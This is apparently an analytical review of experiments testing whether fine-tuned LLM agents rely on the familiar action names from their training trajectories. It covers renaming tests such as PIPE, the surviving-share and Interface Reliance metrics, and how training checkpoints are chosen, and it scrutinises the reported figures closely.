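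The AgentBench shares come from 2023 models, most of them small, and strong current models lose far fewer runs to formatting. The problem remains for small open models, which researchers still use as starting points for agent training. Lyu's results also suggest that the effect has to be measured for each model, since it was large for several 7B models and negligible for the 32B one.

### Is format part of the ability?

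One can reply that the low baseline is correct, because an agent acts only through its output and can't do the job if it can't produce a valid call. A database, for example, won't execute a statement that the model described in prose. On this view, repairing the format really improves the agent.

For the user of a fixed harness, that is right, since the trained agent in the invented example does complete 40 more tasks than the untrained one. Following format instructions is also a general skill, though trajectories that all share one format may teach a model only that format.

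The reply also doesn't justify describing the whole gain as better planning or reasoning. It leaves out the cost of the alternatives too, since the company in the example could have completed 25 of those 40 extra tasks by changing its parser.

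## Tests that rename the actions

A fair baseline doesn't show how much a trained agent depends on the words it saw in training. To test this, researchers keep an environment's tasks and rules, rename its actions and run the same agent again. An agent that has learned what the actions do should read the new names in the prompt and perform about as well as before.

New names may also make a task harder for any model, so evaluators need to run an untrained agent on the rewritten test too. If both agents lose five points, the new wording is a little harder, but if only the trained agent loses points, it probably depended on the old wording.

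### Small changes to household commands

An early version of this test used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on AgentGym's recordings and another on those of Agent-FLAN, a successor to AgentTuning. Both collections include recordings of household tasks. The researchers then changed the commands in four small ways and adjusted the simulator to match. The table gives success rates in per cent.

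| Change to the commands | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | AgentGym's agent | Agent-FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Clean, cool or heat an object "using" an appliance instead of "with" it | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 |
| "move to" instead of "go to" | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| "from desk 1 take cd 1" instead of "take cd 1 from desk 1" | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 |
| "desk1" instead of "desk 1" | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 |
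| Average of the four changes | 20.9 | 37.5 | 38.2 |

Fu and colleagues report average drops of 25.6 points for AgentGym's agent and 30.4 for Agent-FLAN. Their averages include the original score, which makes the drop look smaller, and a fifth test that doesn't change the commands, which makes it look larger. These effects nearly cancel. Across the four tests that do change the commands, the average drops are 24.4 and 29.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the untrained Llama.

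The most damaging change replaced one preposition, and only in the commands for cleaning, cooling and heating. Three of the six household task types never need those commands, yet AgentGym's agent lost 33 points and Agent-FLAN lost 46. The agents' progress rate, which gives credit for intermediate steps, fell much less, from 76.9 to 59.2 for AgentGym's agent. One would expect this of an agent that finds a mug and carries it to the sink but then fails to clean it.

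Every task needs "go to", but the two agents lost only 13 and 16 points when it was renamed. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that contains one solved example, reworded to match the new commands. Any example shows the agent how to move around, but it shows how to clean a mug only if it is of the right type. That may be why the agents handled "move to" better than "using".

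*AgentRM*, by Xia and colleagues, reports the same figures as Fu and colleagues for all three fine-tuned agents, so it is not an independent replication. It adds one agent, in which an untrained Llama makes five attempts at each task and a separately trained model picks the best. This agent scored 54.5% on the original commands and between 48.5% and 54.5% on the four changed versions.

In the fifth test, Fu and colleagues removed the training recordings made in environments that also appear in their evaluation, then retrained both agents. AgentGym's agent completed 5.9% of the household tasks and Agent-FLAN 1.5%, both well below the untrained Llama. The removed recordings made up only 2% of Agent-FLAN's training data (672 of 34,440 samples) but accounted for almost all of its success on the household tasks.

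An agent can do worse after rewording without having memorised the test's commands. Fu and colleagues also trained agents on invented environments, without any ALFWorld recordings, so these agents had no household commands to remember. One, trained on 4,000 samples, completed 36.6% of the household tasks, but only 13.4% when "desk 1" became "desk1". The full version, trained on 32,000 samples, did slightly better on the changed commands than on the originals, so the first agent probably had too little training to be reliable.

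### How PIPE rewrites an interface

These tests cover one environment. Gu and colleagues extended the idea to 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym with a method called PIPE. It places a wrapper, a small program, between the agent and the environment. In the household, a turn works like this:

1. The wrapper replaces the action names in the prompt, so the agent reads "navigate to" where the original has "go to".
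2. The agent writes "navigate to desk 1".
3. The wrapper translates this into "go to desk 1" and passes it to the simulator.
4. The simulator moves the agent and returns an observation. The wrapper replaces any action names in it before the agent sees it.

If the agent writes "go to desk 1", the wrapper blocks the action and replies that "go to" is invalid and that the agent should use "navigate to". The simulator, the goals and the scoring stay the same.

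PIPE has two sets of new names. One consists of synonyms, which several reviewers checked to make sure that they kept the meaning and made no action easier or harder. The other consists of meaningless symbols, numbered z1, z2 and so on. Some examples:

| Environment | Original | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (AgentGym) | go to, take, open | navigate to, grab, unseal | z1, z2, z4 |
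| Web shopping (AgentGym) | search, click | find, press | z1, z2 |
| Crafting (TextCraft) | get, inventory, craft | take, bag, make | z1, z2, z3 |
| Weather tool | get_elevation | fetch_elevation | z10 |
| Household (AgentBench) | THOUGHT, ACTION | THINK, MOVE | z1, z2 |
| Web shopping (AgentBench) | search, click | query, select | z1, z2 |
| Operating system | bash, finish, answer | exec, done, reply | z1, z2, z3 |
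| Knowledge graph | get_neighbors | fetch_neighbors | z2 |

The six AgentBench environments are the household, the operating system, the database, web browsing, web shopping and the knowledge graph. Zeng and colleagues recorded AgentTuning's training data from the same six. The ten from AgentGym are the household, BabyAI, MAZE, Wordle, TextCraft, web shopping, the weather and film tools, BIRD and SciWorld. Gu and colleagues left out several other AgentGym environments because they need internet access. The household and web shopping appear in both benchmarks, so the 16 environments include two pairs that share a simulator.

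The untrained agents on AgentGym are three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) and four open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B). The researchers then fine-tuned the four open models on AgentGym's recordings and tested them again. On AgentBench, the trained agents include AgentLM and Agent-FLAN, and the untrained ones include GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-14B. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

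### Results on AgentBench

AgentLM had the largest drop, in the shop. It scored 61.2 with the original action names, 4.4 when "search" and "click" were renamed "query" and "select", and 3.1 when they were replaced with symbols. In AgentTuning's tests, the two smaller Llama 2 models without agent training scored 4.4 and 7.2 in the same shop. The set-ups differ, but renaming two actions seems to have erased almost all of AgentLM's gain from training.

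Such a collapse can happen easily in the shop because every purchase needs "click", and an agent that buys nothing scores zero. An agent that knows how to compare products can still fail every task if it keeps using that one forbidden word. AgentLM's score of 4.4 shows that it performs very poorly when the shop's actions are renamed, but its training may still have taught it something about shopping.

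Other environments were less affected. Many trained agents remained fairly stable in the database, where the wrapper changes two labels and the agent still writes ordinary SQL. Gu and colleagues also point out that web browsing is close to a single-turn task, so a rejected action has little chance to disrupt the next one.

Agent-FLAN looks more robust in parts of PIPE than in the household test by Fu and colleagues, where it dropped 29 points, but some of its PIPE scores are at or near zero on the original interface. An agent that fails every task can't do worse when the actions are renamed, so a small drop from such a low score isn't evidence of robustness. The same problem affects AgentGym, where the trained Gemma 3 4B solved none of the 25 Wordle puzzles with the original label, three with the synonym and one with the symbol, an average gain of 8 points under rewriting. The test by Fu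 and colleagues is a better guide to how much Agent-FLAN depends on familiar wording, because the agent started at 67.2% and its score could fall a long way. They had also retrained it on Llama 3, so the two tests may not involve quite the same agent.

Several AgentBench rewrites don't change any tools. In the household task, the wrapper replaces the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" with "THINK" and "MOVE" but leaves commands such as "go to" and "take" alone. An agent that writes the right command after the old label fails this test. That failure shows a form of dependence on the interface, but it resembles the formatting failures in the 2023 baselines and doesn't show whether the agent understands "go to". In the database and operating system tasks, the wrapper likewise renames the types of reply and leaves the SQL and bash commands inside them unchanged. The shopping, knowledge graph and web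 browsing tasks come closer to the stated aim, because the wrapper renames the operations themselves.

The AgentBench household scores are all multiples of 5, including scores such as 15 and 85, which would require half a task on the stated test set of 50. Multiples of 5 would fit a test with 20 tasks. If the researchers used 20, each task is worth five points, and a 10-point difference between interfaces is weak evidence because it comes from only two tasks.

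One of the failed runs that Gu and colleagues print is also hard to interpret. The agent had to use a database table to find the total number of medals won by the United States. It never queried the table and gave the column heading "Total" as its answer. It then invented two further questions from the user and answered them with "Gold" and "Bronze". The researchers present this as a failure caused by the interface. But the agent used the new action name, "Reply", correctly, so either the unfamiliar format confused it in some other way or it would have failed this task anyway.

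### The same models before and after training

The AgentGym results are easier to interpret because we can compare each trained agent directly with the same model before fine-tuning. SciWorld, which simulates school science experiments, is the most informative environment because it has 200 test tasks, the untrained models start well above zero, and all four models improve a great deal. Each cell in the table gives the scores with the original names, with synonyms and with symbols.

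| Model | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 / 55.3 / 50.8 | 86.2 / 67.1 / 59.5 | 26.1 / 11.8 / 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6 / 51.2 / 50.3 | 81.2 / 65.5 / 54.5 | 26.6 / 14.3 / 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.3 / 41.9 / 41.7 | 82.2 / 53.0 / 51.2 | 33.9 / 11.1 / 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.7 / 35.8 / 29.7 | 84.7 / 57.1 / 50.6 | 46.0 / 21.4 / 20.8 |

All four trained agents lost 16 to 34 points under each set of new names, while the untrained versions lost 3 to 9. Training still helped in every case, but much less than it did with the original names.

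The surviving share expresses this as a single number. It is the gain from training on a rewritten interface $I'$, divided by the gain on the original interface $I$:

$$S(I') = \frac{\mathrm{Score}(\pi_{\text{trained}};E,I') - \mathrm{Score}(\pi_{\text{untrained}};E,I')}{\mathrm{Score}(\pi_{\text{trained}};E,I) - \mathrm{Score}(\pi_{\text{untrained}};E,I)}.$$

A value of 1 means the whole gain survives, and 0 means the trained agent does no better than the untrained one once the names change. A negative value means the trained agent does worse. Because the untrained agent faces the same new names, the share accounts for any extra difficulty that affects both agents.

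For Qwen3-8B in SciWorld, the surviving share is 45% (11.8/26.1) with synonyms and 33% (8.7/26.1) with symbols. For the other three models, it ranges from 33% to 54% with synonyms and from 16% to 45% with symbols. Fu and colleagues' household results are similar, at about 42% for AgentGym's agent and 39% for Agent-FLAN, averaged over the four changes. Those two figures are rough because the agents may not have started from exactly the Llama model in the comparison.

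In other environments, the picture for Qwen3-8B is very different. The table gives the gain from training in points, with losses as negative numbers.

| Environment | Test tasks | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 200 | 75.7 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 89% / 93% |
| SciWorld | 200 | 26.1 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 45% / 33% |
| Household | 200 | 5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 | negative |
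| TextCraft | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | gain too small |
| BIRD | 200 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | no original gain |
| Weather tool | 20 | −25.0 | −20.0 | −20.0 | no original gain |
| Wordle | 25 | −68.0 | −76.0 | −92.0 | no original gain |

In the household environment, training made Qwen3-8B slightly better with the original action names and clearly worse with new ones. Someone who looked only at the ordinary score would choose the trained agent, even for a household with different command names, where the untrained one does better. This change of direction is worth noting, but the exact ratios (about −2 with synonyms and −3 with symbols) mean little because the original gain of 5 points is small enough to be partly chance.

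The surviving share is useful only when the original gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. On TextCraft, training added 2 points with the original names and 11 with symbols, which would give a surviving share of 550%. This doesn't show that training worked better because the names were meaningless, since a small change in the 2-point gain would change the share greatly.

In some environments, training lowered scores even on the original interface. Qwen3-8B solved 22 of 25 Wordle puzzles before training and 5 afterwards, Qwen3-14B went from 25 to 8, and Gemma 3 12B from 11 to 2. Scores in the maze also fell. Renaming can't explain these drops, since the tests used the same names as the recordings. The recordings may have been worse than what the models could already do, since GPT-4-Turbo had only added thoughts to ready-made moves. A model that imitates these thoughts may stop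 working through the puzzle in its own way. In 2024, training on the same kind of recordings raised Llama-2-Chat-7B from 0% to 36%, which suggests that they can improve a weak model but make a stronger one worse.

### Why most of the shopping gain survived

The shop is the main counterexample to the idea that trained agents learn only the action strings. When synonyms replace the action names, the surviving share is 89% for Qwen3-8B, 94% for Qwen3-14B, 89% for Gemma 3 12B and 68% for Gemma 3 4B. When symbols replace them, it is above 90% for all four models. However, AgentLM had lost almost everything in the same shop on AgentBench.

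The two groups of agents differ in several ways. AgentLM is based on Llama 2, from 2023, and the four fine-tuned models are newer. AgentTuning had only 351 shopping recordings, while AgentGym's collection has 3,930. The synonyms and the harness also differ. These results can't show which difference mattered most, but they do show that training in this shop doesn't always produce an agent that depends on the word "click".

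PIPE changes the action names but leaves the reply format, page layout, observation wording and ten-round limit as they were in the recordings. An agent can therefore keep its learned routine when "click" becomes "press", so a high surviving share doesn't mean that the agents learned to shop in general.

The untrained scores in the shop were also very low. Qwen3-8B scored 10.8 and Qwen3-14B scored 9.6, both below the 11.6 that Llama-2-7B scored on AgentBench in 2023. It seems unlikely that the newer models are worse at choosing products. Some of the 75.7-point gain may come from learning the reply format or learning to buy before the rounds run out. Changing only the action names leaves that part intact, so it raises the share of the gain that survives renaming.

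The low baseline also affects the comparison of drops. The untrained Qwen3-8B's score rose slightly under rewriting, to 13.3 and 14.6, while the trained agent lost 6.0 and 1.7 points. But the untrained agent had fewer than 11 points to lose. SciWorld allows a better comparison of trained and untrained agents' stability, because the untrained models start between 39 and 66 there.

These shopping scores can't be success rates, although Gu and colleagues list that as the metric. A success rate over 200 tasks is always a multiple of 0.5, and 10.76 and 86.41 are not. Gu and colleagues probably averaged a reward that gives partial credit. So the trained Qwen3-8B's 86.41 can't be compared with the 73.5 or 76.5 that Xi and colleagues reported for Llama 2, which were success rates.

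### Untrained models also lose points

Renaming the actions changed some untrained models' scores sharply. In the shop, one of the three OpenAI models fell from 21.9 to 6.7 with synonyms and 7.3 with symbols, a loss of about two thirds. Gemma 3 4B fell from 28.3 to 11.6 with synonyms and 16.1 with symbols. Other untrained models improved, and one of the OpenAI models gained 13 points in SciWorld with synonyms.

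BIRD provides the clearest example that a model can depend on a familiar interface before any training on agent trajectories. The agent answers each question with one SQL query inside a code block, and the wrapper changes only the block's label, from "sql" to "query" or "z". The untrained Gemma 3 4B fell from 9% to 1% with "query" and 0.5% with "z". The untrained Qwen3-8B fell from 14.5% to 11.5% and 2.5%, a larger loss than its trained version had. Programmers commonly label SQL code "sql", so both models had presumably seen that label many times in ordinary training.

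In the preprint, Gu and colleagues wrote that models without trajectory training "remain largely stable". In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they write more cautiously that trajectory training "can amplify" reliance on the trained interface, that the sharp drops occur "in several environments", and that other agents are "often more stable". The scores fit the later wording better. The SciWorld and household results support the original concern, but most of the AgentGym shopping results and the losses of some models without trajectory training count against a general rule.

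### Calls to names that no longer exist

Because a lower score doesn't show why an agent failed, Gu and colleagues counted how often agents used action names that the wrapper had replaced. In one household run, the agent had to inspect a CD under a lamp, and the prompt listed "navigate to" among the valid actions. The agent wrote "go to desk 1" and was told that "go to" was invalid and that it should use "navigate to". Its next action was "go to drawer 1". In a shopping run, an agent tried to select a colour with "click", received an error message giving the correct word, "press", and then used "click" again to try to select a size.

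The table gives the average number of such calls per task, first with synonyms and then with symbols.

| Trained agent | Household | SciWorld | Web shopping | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 / 0.39 | 3.69 / 6.70 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 2.31 / 9.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 / 0.28 | 3.90 / 5.31 | 0.39 / 0.01 | 1.21 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.51 / 2.08 | 13.22 / 14.27 | 4.02 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 1.34 |
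| Gemma 3 12B | 1.76 / 1.23 | 8.27 / 11.37 | 1.45 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

In the household and SciWorld, no untrained agent averaged more than 0.27 such calls per task. In the shop, the highest untrained average was 0.43, again from Gemma 3 4B. BIRD is the exception, which is consistent with its scores. The untrained Gemma 3 4B used the old "sql" label 6.91 times per question when a synonym replaced it, and GPT-4o-mini used it about once per question with either new label.

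The error message names the right word, so an agent that learned from it would use each old name at most once. In the shop, only two names changed, so four old calls per task must include repetitions. Gemma 3 4B wasted about four of its ten rounds on old names, and its score fell from 85.8 to 50.6. SciWorld is less clear-cut because it has 26 names. An average of 3.7 old calls could come from an agent that tries four old names once each and corrects itself every time, or from one that repeats a single name. Gemma 3 4B's 13 or 14 old calls are harder to explain as separate slips, since a recorded SciWorld solution has only about 20 rounds.

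In the household and the shop, every trained agent used the old names more often with synonyms than with symbols, even though symbols are supposed to be the harder test because they remove the meaning of the name. Gemma 3 4B scored 75.0 in the shop with symbols, 24 points more than with synonyms. A word like "press" may lead the model to produce "click", whereas "z2" resembles nothing in the recordings, so the model has to copy it from the prompt. The pattern was reversed in SciWorld, where an agent has to keep track of 26 meaningless symbols and may fall back on familiar words when it loses track.

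The use of old action names doesn't account for all the lost points. In the household environment, Qwen3-8B used fewer old names when the new names were symbols than when they were synonyms (0.39 per task compared with 0.83), but it fell further behind its untrained version. It apparently used the symbols, but less effectively than the synonyms. It might have chosen the wrong symbol, or planned poorly because the text no longer resembled its training text. Counts of old names don't capture either kind of error.

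### Number of actions and amount of training

To explain the differences between environments, Gu and colleagues argue that an agent learns what its tools do in "loose" environments, where it has few tools and many or long recordings. It is more likely to memorise the surface form, they say, in "high-pressure" environments, where it has to learn many tools from limited data.

The shop, with two action names and 3,930 recordings, and SciWorld, with 26 names and 2,120 recordings, both fit this explanation. The household lies in between, with 13 names and 2,420 recordings. TextCraft has only 374 recordings, but it has three names and its runs last about eight rounds. The trained agents lost between 4 and 8.5 points on average in TextCraft, no more than some of the untrained ones.

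The weather tool doesn't fit. It has 19 names and 311 recordings, or about 16 recordings per name, compared with 82 in SciWorld and 186 in the household, so it should produce the strongest dependence. But three of the four trained agents never used an old name there, and the fourth did so once in 20 tasks. Their average score changes ranged from −10 to +2.5 points, within the range of the untrained agents. With only 20 test tasks, the scores are too coarse to prove much, but the near absence of old names is stronger evidence.

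One possible reason is that the weather tool uses function names such as "get_current_temp", which look like code. Models see many such functions in ordinary training, each time with different names, and have to copy the names from the documentation. "Go to" and "pick up" are everyday phrases that a model can produce without copying them from a list. If so, the style of the names matters as well as their number. The researchers did not test this, but could easily do so by giving the household actions function-style names before training.

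AgentBench's shop is a second difficulty for the explanation. It also has just two action names. Its 351 recordings give about 175 per name, nearly as many as AgentGym's household has, yet AgentLM still collapsed there. Perhaps 351 recordings are too few in total, or perhaps the older base model is the cause. To separate these causes, someone would have to train one model on different amounts of data from one environment and rename the actions each time.

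### What else changes with the names

The wrapper replaces action names wherever they occur in the text. Some are also ordinary words, so "examine" became "inspect" in the goal of the CD task. With symbols, the same rule would produce a goal like "z12 the cd with the desklamp". The simulator still checks for the same lit lamp, but the agent no longer receives the same instructions.

The effect is stronger in TextCraft. The instructions remain readable with synonyms, since "craft" becomes "make" and "inventory" becomes "bag". With symbols, the agent reads that it has recipes to "z3 items in Minecraft" and that it can "look-up the game z2 by z2". The instructions don't explain what z3 means, so the agent has to work it out from the pattern of the recipes, which show a target object followed by the word "using" and a list of ingredients.

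So the symbol version tests both whether an agent can let go of old names and whether it can guess the meaning of new ones from context. A real change of interface would normally come with documentation, so a fairer version would keep the ordinary words in the instructions and add a line such as "z3: combine ingredients into a new item". Until someone runs that version, the synonym results are the better estimate of how much a normal renaming would lower scores, though phrases such as "unseal drawer 1" are also unnatural.

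The untrained agents' results limit how much of the drop these oddities can explain, because those agents read the same garbled instructions and lost far fewer points in SciWorld than the trained agents did. The oddities could still hurt trained agents more, for instance if fine-tuning on one style of prompt makes a model worse at reading any unusual text. Part of the drop would then reflect a general loss of flexibility, and the surviving share would measure both that loss and the dependence on old names.

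PIPE also bans the old names, whereas a company that renames its commands can often keep the old ones working for a while. The ban is useful in a test because an agent that keeps using the old names visibly fails. But an agent that prefers "go to" and can switch when necessary may score as well as one with no preference. To detect such a preference, Gu and colleagues ran a separate test in which the agent can use either name.

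## Measuring preference for the trained names

Gu and colleagues measure which names an agent prefers by allowing both the old name and a synonym for every action and counting how often the agent uses each. They call this measure Interface Reliance (IR).

### How the count works

In the knowledge graph environment, the prompt lists the tool "get_relations" and gives "list_relations" as an alias. Both names do the same thing, so the choice between them doesn't affect the task. The researchers run all the tasks twice, once with the old names first and once with the synonyms first, because a model may favour whichever name comes first.

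For task $k$, let $a_k$ be the number of times the agent uses the original names and $b_k$ the number of times it uses the synonyms. Over $K$ tasks,

$$\mathrm{IR} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}\right)^{1/K}.$$

The smoothing constant $\alpha$, normally 1, keeps the ratio finite when an agent never uses one of the names. The formula gives the geometric mean of the per-task ratios. A value above 1 indicates a preference for the old names, and a value below 1 a preference for the synonyms.

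Gu and colleagues justify the geometric mean with results for GPT-3.5-turbo in BabyAI. In many tasks, the model used a new name once and never used an old one, which gives a ratio of $(0+1)/(1+1) = 0.5$. In many others, it used old names 20 times and never used a new one, which gives a ratio of 21. The arithmetic mean of these two ratios is 10.75, nearly all of it from the second task. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 21} \approx 3.2$. They also found that an agent tends to keep the name it picks early in a run, so 20 calls with the same name are closer to one choice than to 20 separate ones.

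By that reasoning, even 3.2 is too high, because the agent chose each set of names once. On the logarithmic scale, the long task still counts more than four times as much as the short one. Run length also limits the maximum IR. An agent that uses only old names scores 5 in runs of four calls and 21 in runs of 20, although its preference is complete in both cases.

The paper also describes two ways of combining results from the two listing orders. The main text averages the counts before taking the ratio, while the appendix computes a logarithmic score for each order and averages those scores. Suppose an agent uses the old names all 20 times when they come first, and each set of names 10 times when the synonyms come first. The first method gives 2.7 and the second gives 4.6.

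### Preferences before and after training

On AgentGym, the same four models took the test before and after fine-tuning. Each cell shows IR before training, then after.

| Model | Household | BabyAI | MAZE | SciWorld | Weather tool | Wordle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.99 → 4.37 | 1.05 → 1.55 | 0.96 → 1.22 | 0.88 → 7.69 | 0.96 → 0.91 | 1.03 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 → 1.75 | 1.08 → 1.80 | 0.96 → 1.15 | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.84 → 1.69 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
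| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 → 1.42 | 0.94 → 1.22 | 1.02 → 1.01 | 0.53 → 2.65 | 1.05 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.02 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.11 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.79 → 3.94 | 0.85 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.97 |

Training created a clear preference for the old names in SciWorld and, for some models, in the household environment. It had little effect in MAZE and Wordle, and mostly little effect in the weather tool.

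Gemma 3 4B has the highest IR in SciWorld after training, but training changed Gemma 3 12B more. Before training, Gemma 3 12B used the synonyms over four times as often as the old names. Training raised its IR 19-fold, compared with about 9-fold for Gemma 3 4B. Measuring IR only after training would not show this difference.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, found a more extreme case. They further trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one of five interchangeable language-detection tools. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% of choices to 12.8%, still below the 20% expected if it chose evenly among the five. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that training had made it less likely to choose the tool.

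For AgentBench, Gu and colleagues report no values for Llama 2, AgentLM's base model. The comparison therefore uses two other models without this training.

| Environment | GPT-3.5-turbo | Qwen3-14B | AgentLM-13B | AgentLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.96 | 1.23 | 15.50 | 9.91 |
| Database | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 2.20 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Operating system | 2.72 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 3.90 |
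| Web shopping | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

AgentLM-70B scored 3.90 on the operating system task, but agent training may explain less of that score than it seems to. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 2.72 on the same task. One of the choices is between "bash" and "exec", and ordinary training text probably makes "bash" the more natural word for a terminal command.

AgentLM-13B's IR of 15.50 in the household environment is the highest value in either table. The names here are only the reply labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION". With $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 2, the agent's IR was 29.81, 15.50 and 8.34. An agent that used the old names 14.5 times per task and never used the new ones would score almost the same, with 30, 15.5 and 8.25. AgentLM-13B evidently used the old names nearly every time, so the 15.50 reflects the length of its runs, not a 15-to-1 ratio of old names to new ones.

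Despite this near-total preference, AgentLM-13B still scored 30 when PIPE required the synonym labels, compared with 40 on the original interface. It scored 0 with symbols. So an agent can strongly prefer the original wording and still complete some tasks with a readable alternative.

In the database environment, preference for the trained names matches the score drops more closely. AgentLM-70B, with an IR of 2.20, fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and to 13.3 with symbols. AgentLM-13B, with an IR of 1.23, stayed at 38.

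### What a value of 1 can hide

An agent can score an IR of 1 by using the two names equally often. An agent that always takes whichever name comes first also scores 1, because the two listing orders cancel out, as does an agent that makes no recognisable call, since its ratio is $\alpha/\alpha$.

Even recent models often pick the tool listed first. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on pairs of equivalent tools. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, every model picked the first in 92–100% of trials. When an email request needed a field that only one tool had, all five chose the right tool even if it came second. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that, with identical listings, the first tool's share was 72 points higher than the second's in two small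 models. In one of them, the gap vanished when only one tool could handle the request. In the IR test, both names always work, so list order can determine which one a model picks.

The IR data contain a sign of the same behaviour. Gu and colleagues also published arithmetic means to show how unstable they are. In AgentGym's household environment, the untrained models have arithmetic means between 7.9 and 9.3, although their geometric means are all close to 1. If the models had mixed old and new names evenly within each run, both means would be near 1. They must have used mostly one set of names in some runs and the other set in others. This pattern would appear if the models used whichever set was listed first, but also if they picked a set at random for each run.

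(That table contains an error. For the trained Gemma 3 4B in SciWorld, it gives an arithmetic mean of 0.25 where the geometric mean is 7.69, and an arithmetic mean can't be lower than the geometric mean of the same ratios. All the figures would fit if the table divided new names by old ones. The household argument works either way.)

Blankenstein and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by measuring the two preferences separately. If $P_i$ is the share of choices that go to option $i$ of $K$, the bias is

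$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

They calculate it once for the tools and once for the positions in the list. With two names, an agent that always takes the first one listed has a name bias of 0 and a position bias of 0.5. An agent that mixes the names evenly regardless of order has 0 for both. IR would be 1 for both agents.

### No preference, yet a collapse

IR and the rewritten tests conflict most on the shop task in AgentBench. AgentLM-13B has an IR of 1.00, although its score collapsed when PIPE banned "search" and "click". AgentLM-70B, with an IR of 0.93, fell from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols. A broken wrapper can't explain these drops, because GPT-3.5-turbo improved from 46.0 to 56.4 and 50.5 in the same tests.

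AgentLM may follow the list order. If so, it used "query" and "select" whenever they came first, so it can write them, and its collapse must have some other cause, perhaps the changed instructions. In Liu and colleagues' shopping prompt, "search" and "click" also appear in the explanation of the rules and in a worked example. When both the old and new names are available, the prompt still resembles the one AgentLM saw in training, but PIPE weakens that resemblance throughout the text by removing the old words.

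AgentLM may also mix the names evenly and keep doing so under the ban. AgentTuning's shopping recordings average about four actions. If each action had a 50% chance of using a banned name, only one four-action run in 16 would avoid them all. If a single banned name ruined the run, AgentLM-13B's original score of 61.2 would drop to about 3.8, close to the 4.4 and 3.1 it scored. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the wrapper returns an error message that gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

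A third explanation is that the prompt with both names confused AgentLM-13B so much that it made no calls the counter could recognise. That would produce exactly 1.00 at every value of $\alpha$, as observed. It can't fully explain the result for AgentLM-70B, which must have made some recognisable calls because its IR changed slightly with $\alpha$.

Separate counts for the two listing orders would distinguish these explanations, together with the scores from the same runs:

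| Explanation | Names used when the old ones come first | Names used when the new ones come first | Score with both names allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the list order | old | new | should stay high |
| Mixes evenly | both | both | should stay high |
| Makes no recognisable calls | none | none | near zero |

The number of banned names that AgentLM used in the rewritten shop would also help. An agent that mixes names evenly should use many banned ones, while an agent that follows the list should use few. Gu and colleagues published these counts for AgentGym but not for AgentBench. They also give no IR for AgentGym's shop, where the trained agents kept most of their gains, so the two shops can't be compared on this measure.

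### Eight epochs of training

Gu and colleagues also tracked how preference and scores change during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentTuning's recordings for eight epochs (complete passes through the data) and tested the model after each one.

In the database environment, early training raised the score on the original interface but lowered the scores on the rewritten ones, and IR rose. With more training, the rewritten scores recovered, the gap narrowed and IR fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the agent first relied more on the familiar wording and later learned more about what the actions do.

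In the operating system environment, the agent recovered less, and mostly with symbols. This suggests that the shortcut is easier to overcome when names have no meaning, although the paper interprets the result the opposite way. This reading fits better with the household and shopping results in AgentGym, where trained agents fell back on old names more often with synonyms than with symbols.

No such recovery occurred in SciWorld. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B on AgentGym's SciWorld recordings, also for eight epochs. Throughout training, both models kept a high original score and much lower rewritten scores. Their IR also stayed high, and Gemma's was higher than Qwen's.

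The agents in the earlier AgentGym tests had trained for only one epoch. If other environments behave like the database, some of the losses under renaming could shrink with longer training, though probably not in SciWorld. There are only a few of these curves, so small rises and falls within them may be due to chance.

### Choosing which version to keep

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and developers have to choose one. In an invented example, a checkpoint from the second epoch completes 44% of the database tasks with the original names and 30% with synonyms, while one from the seventh completes 43% and 41%. A developer who looks only at the original score would keep the earlier checkpoint, gaining three tasks out of 300 on the original interface but losing 11 percentage points on the renamed one. Whether this happens in practice depends on when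 the original score peaks. If it peaks in the final epoch, the usual rule of keeping the checkpoint with the highest original score also selects the less brittle model.

Developers do choose agents by success on familiar kinds of task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests each checkpoint on held-out questions and keeps the best, instead of using the more traditional criterion, validation loss. Validation loss measures how poorly the model predicts recordings it hasn't trained on. It was lowest after about one epoch, but success on the questions kept improving for several more.

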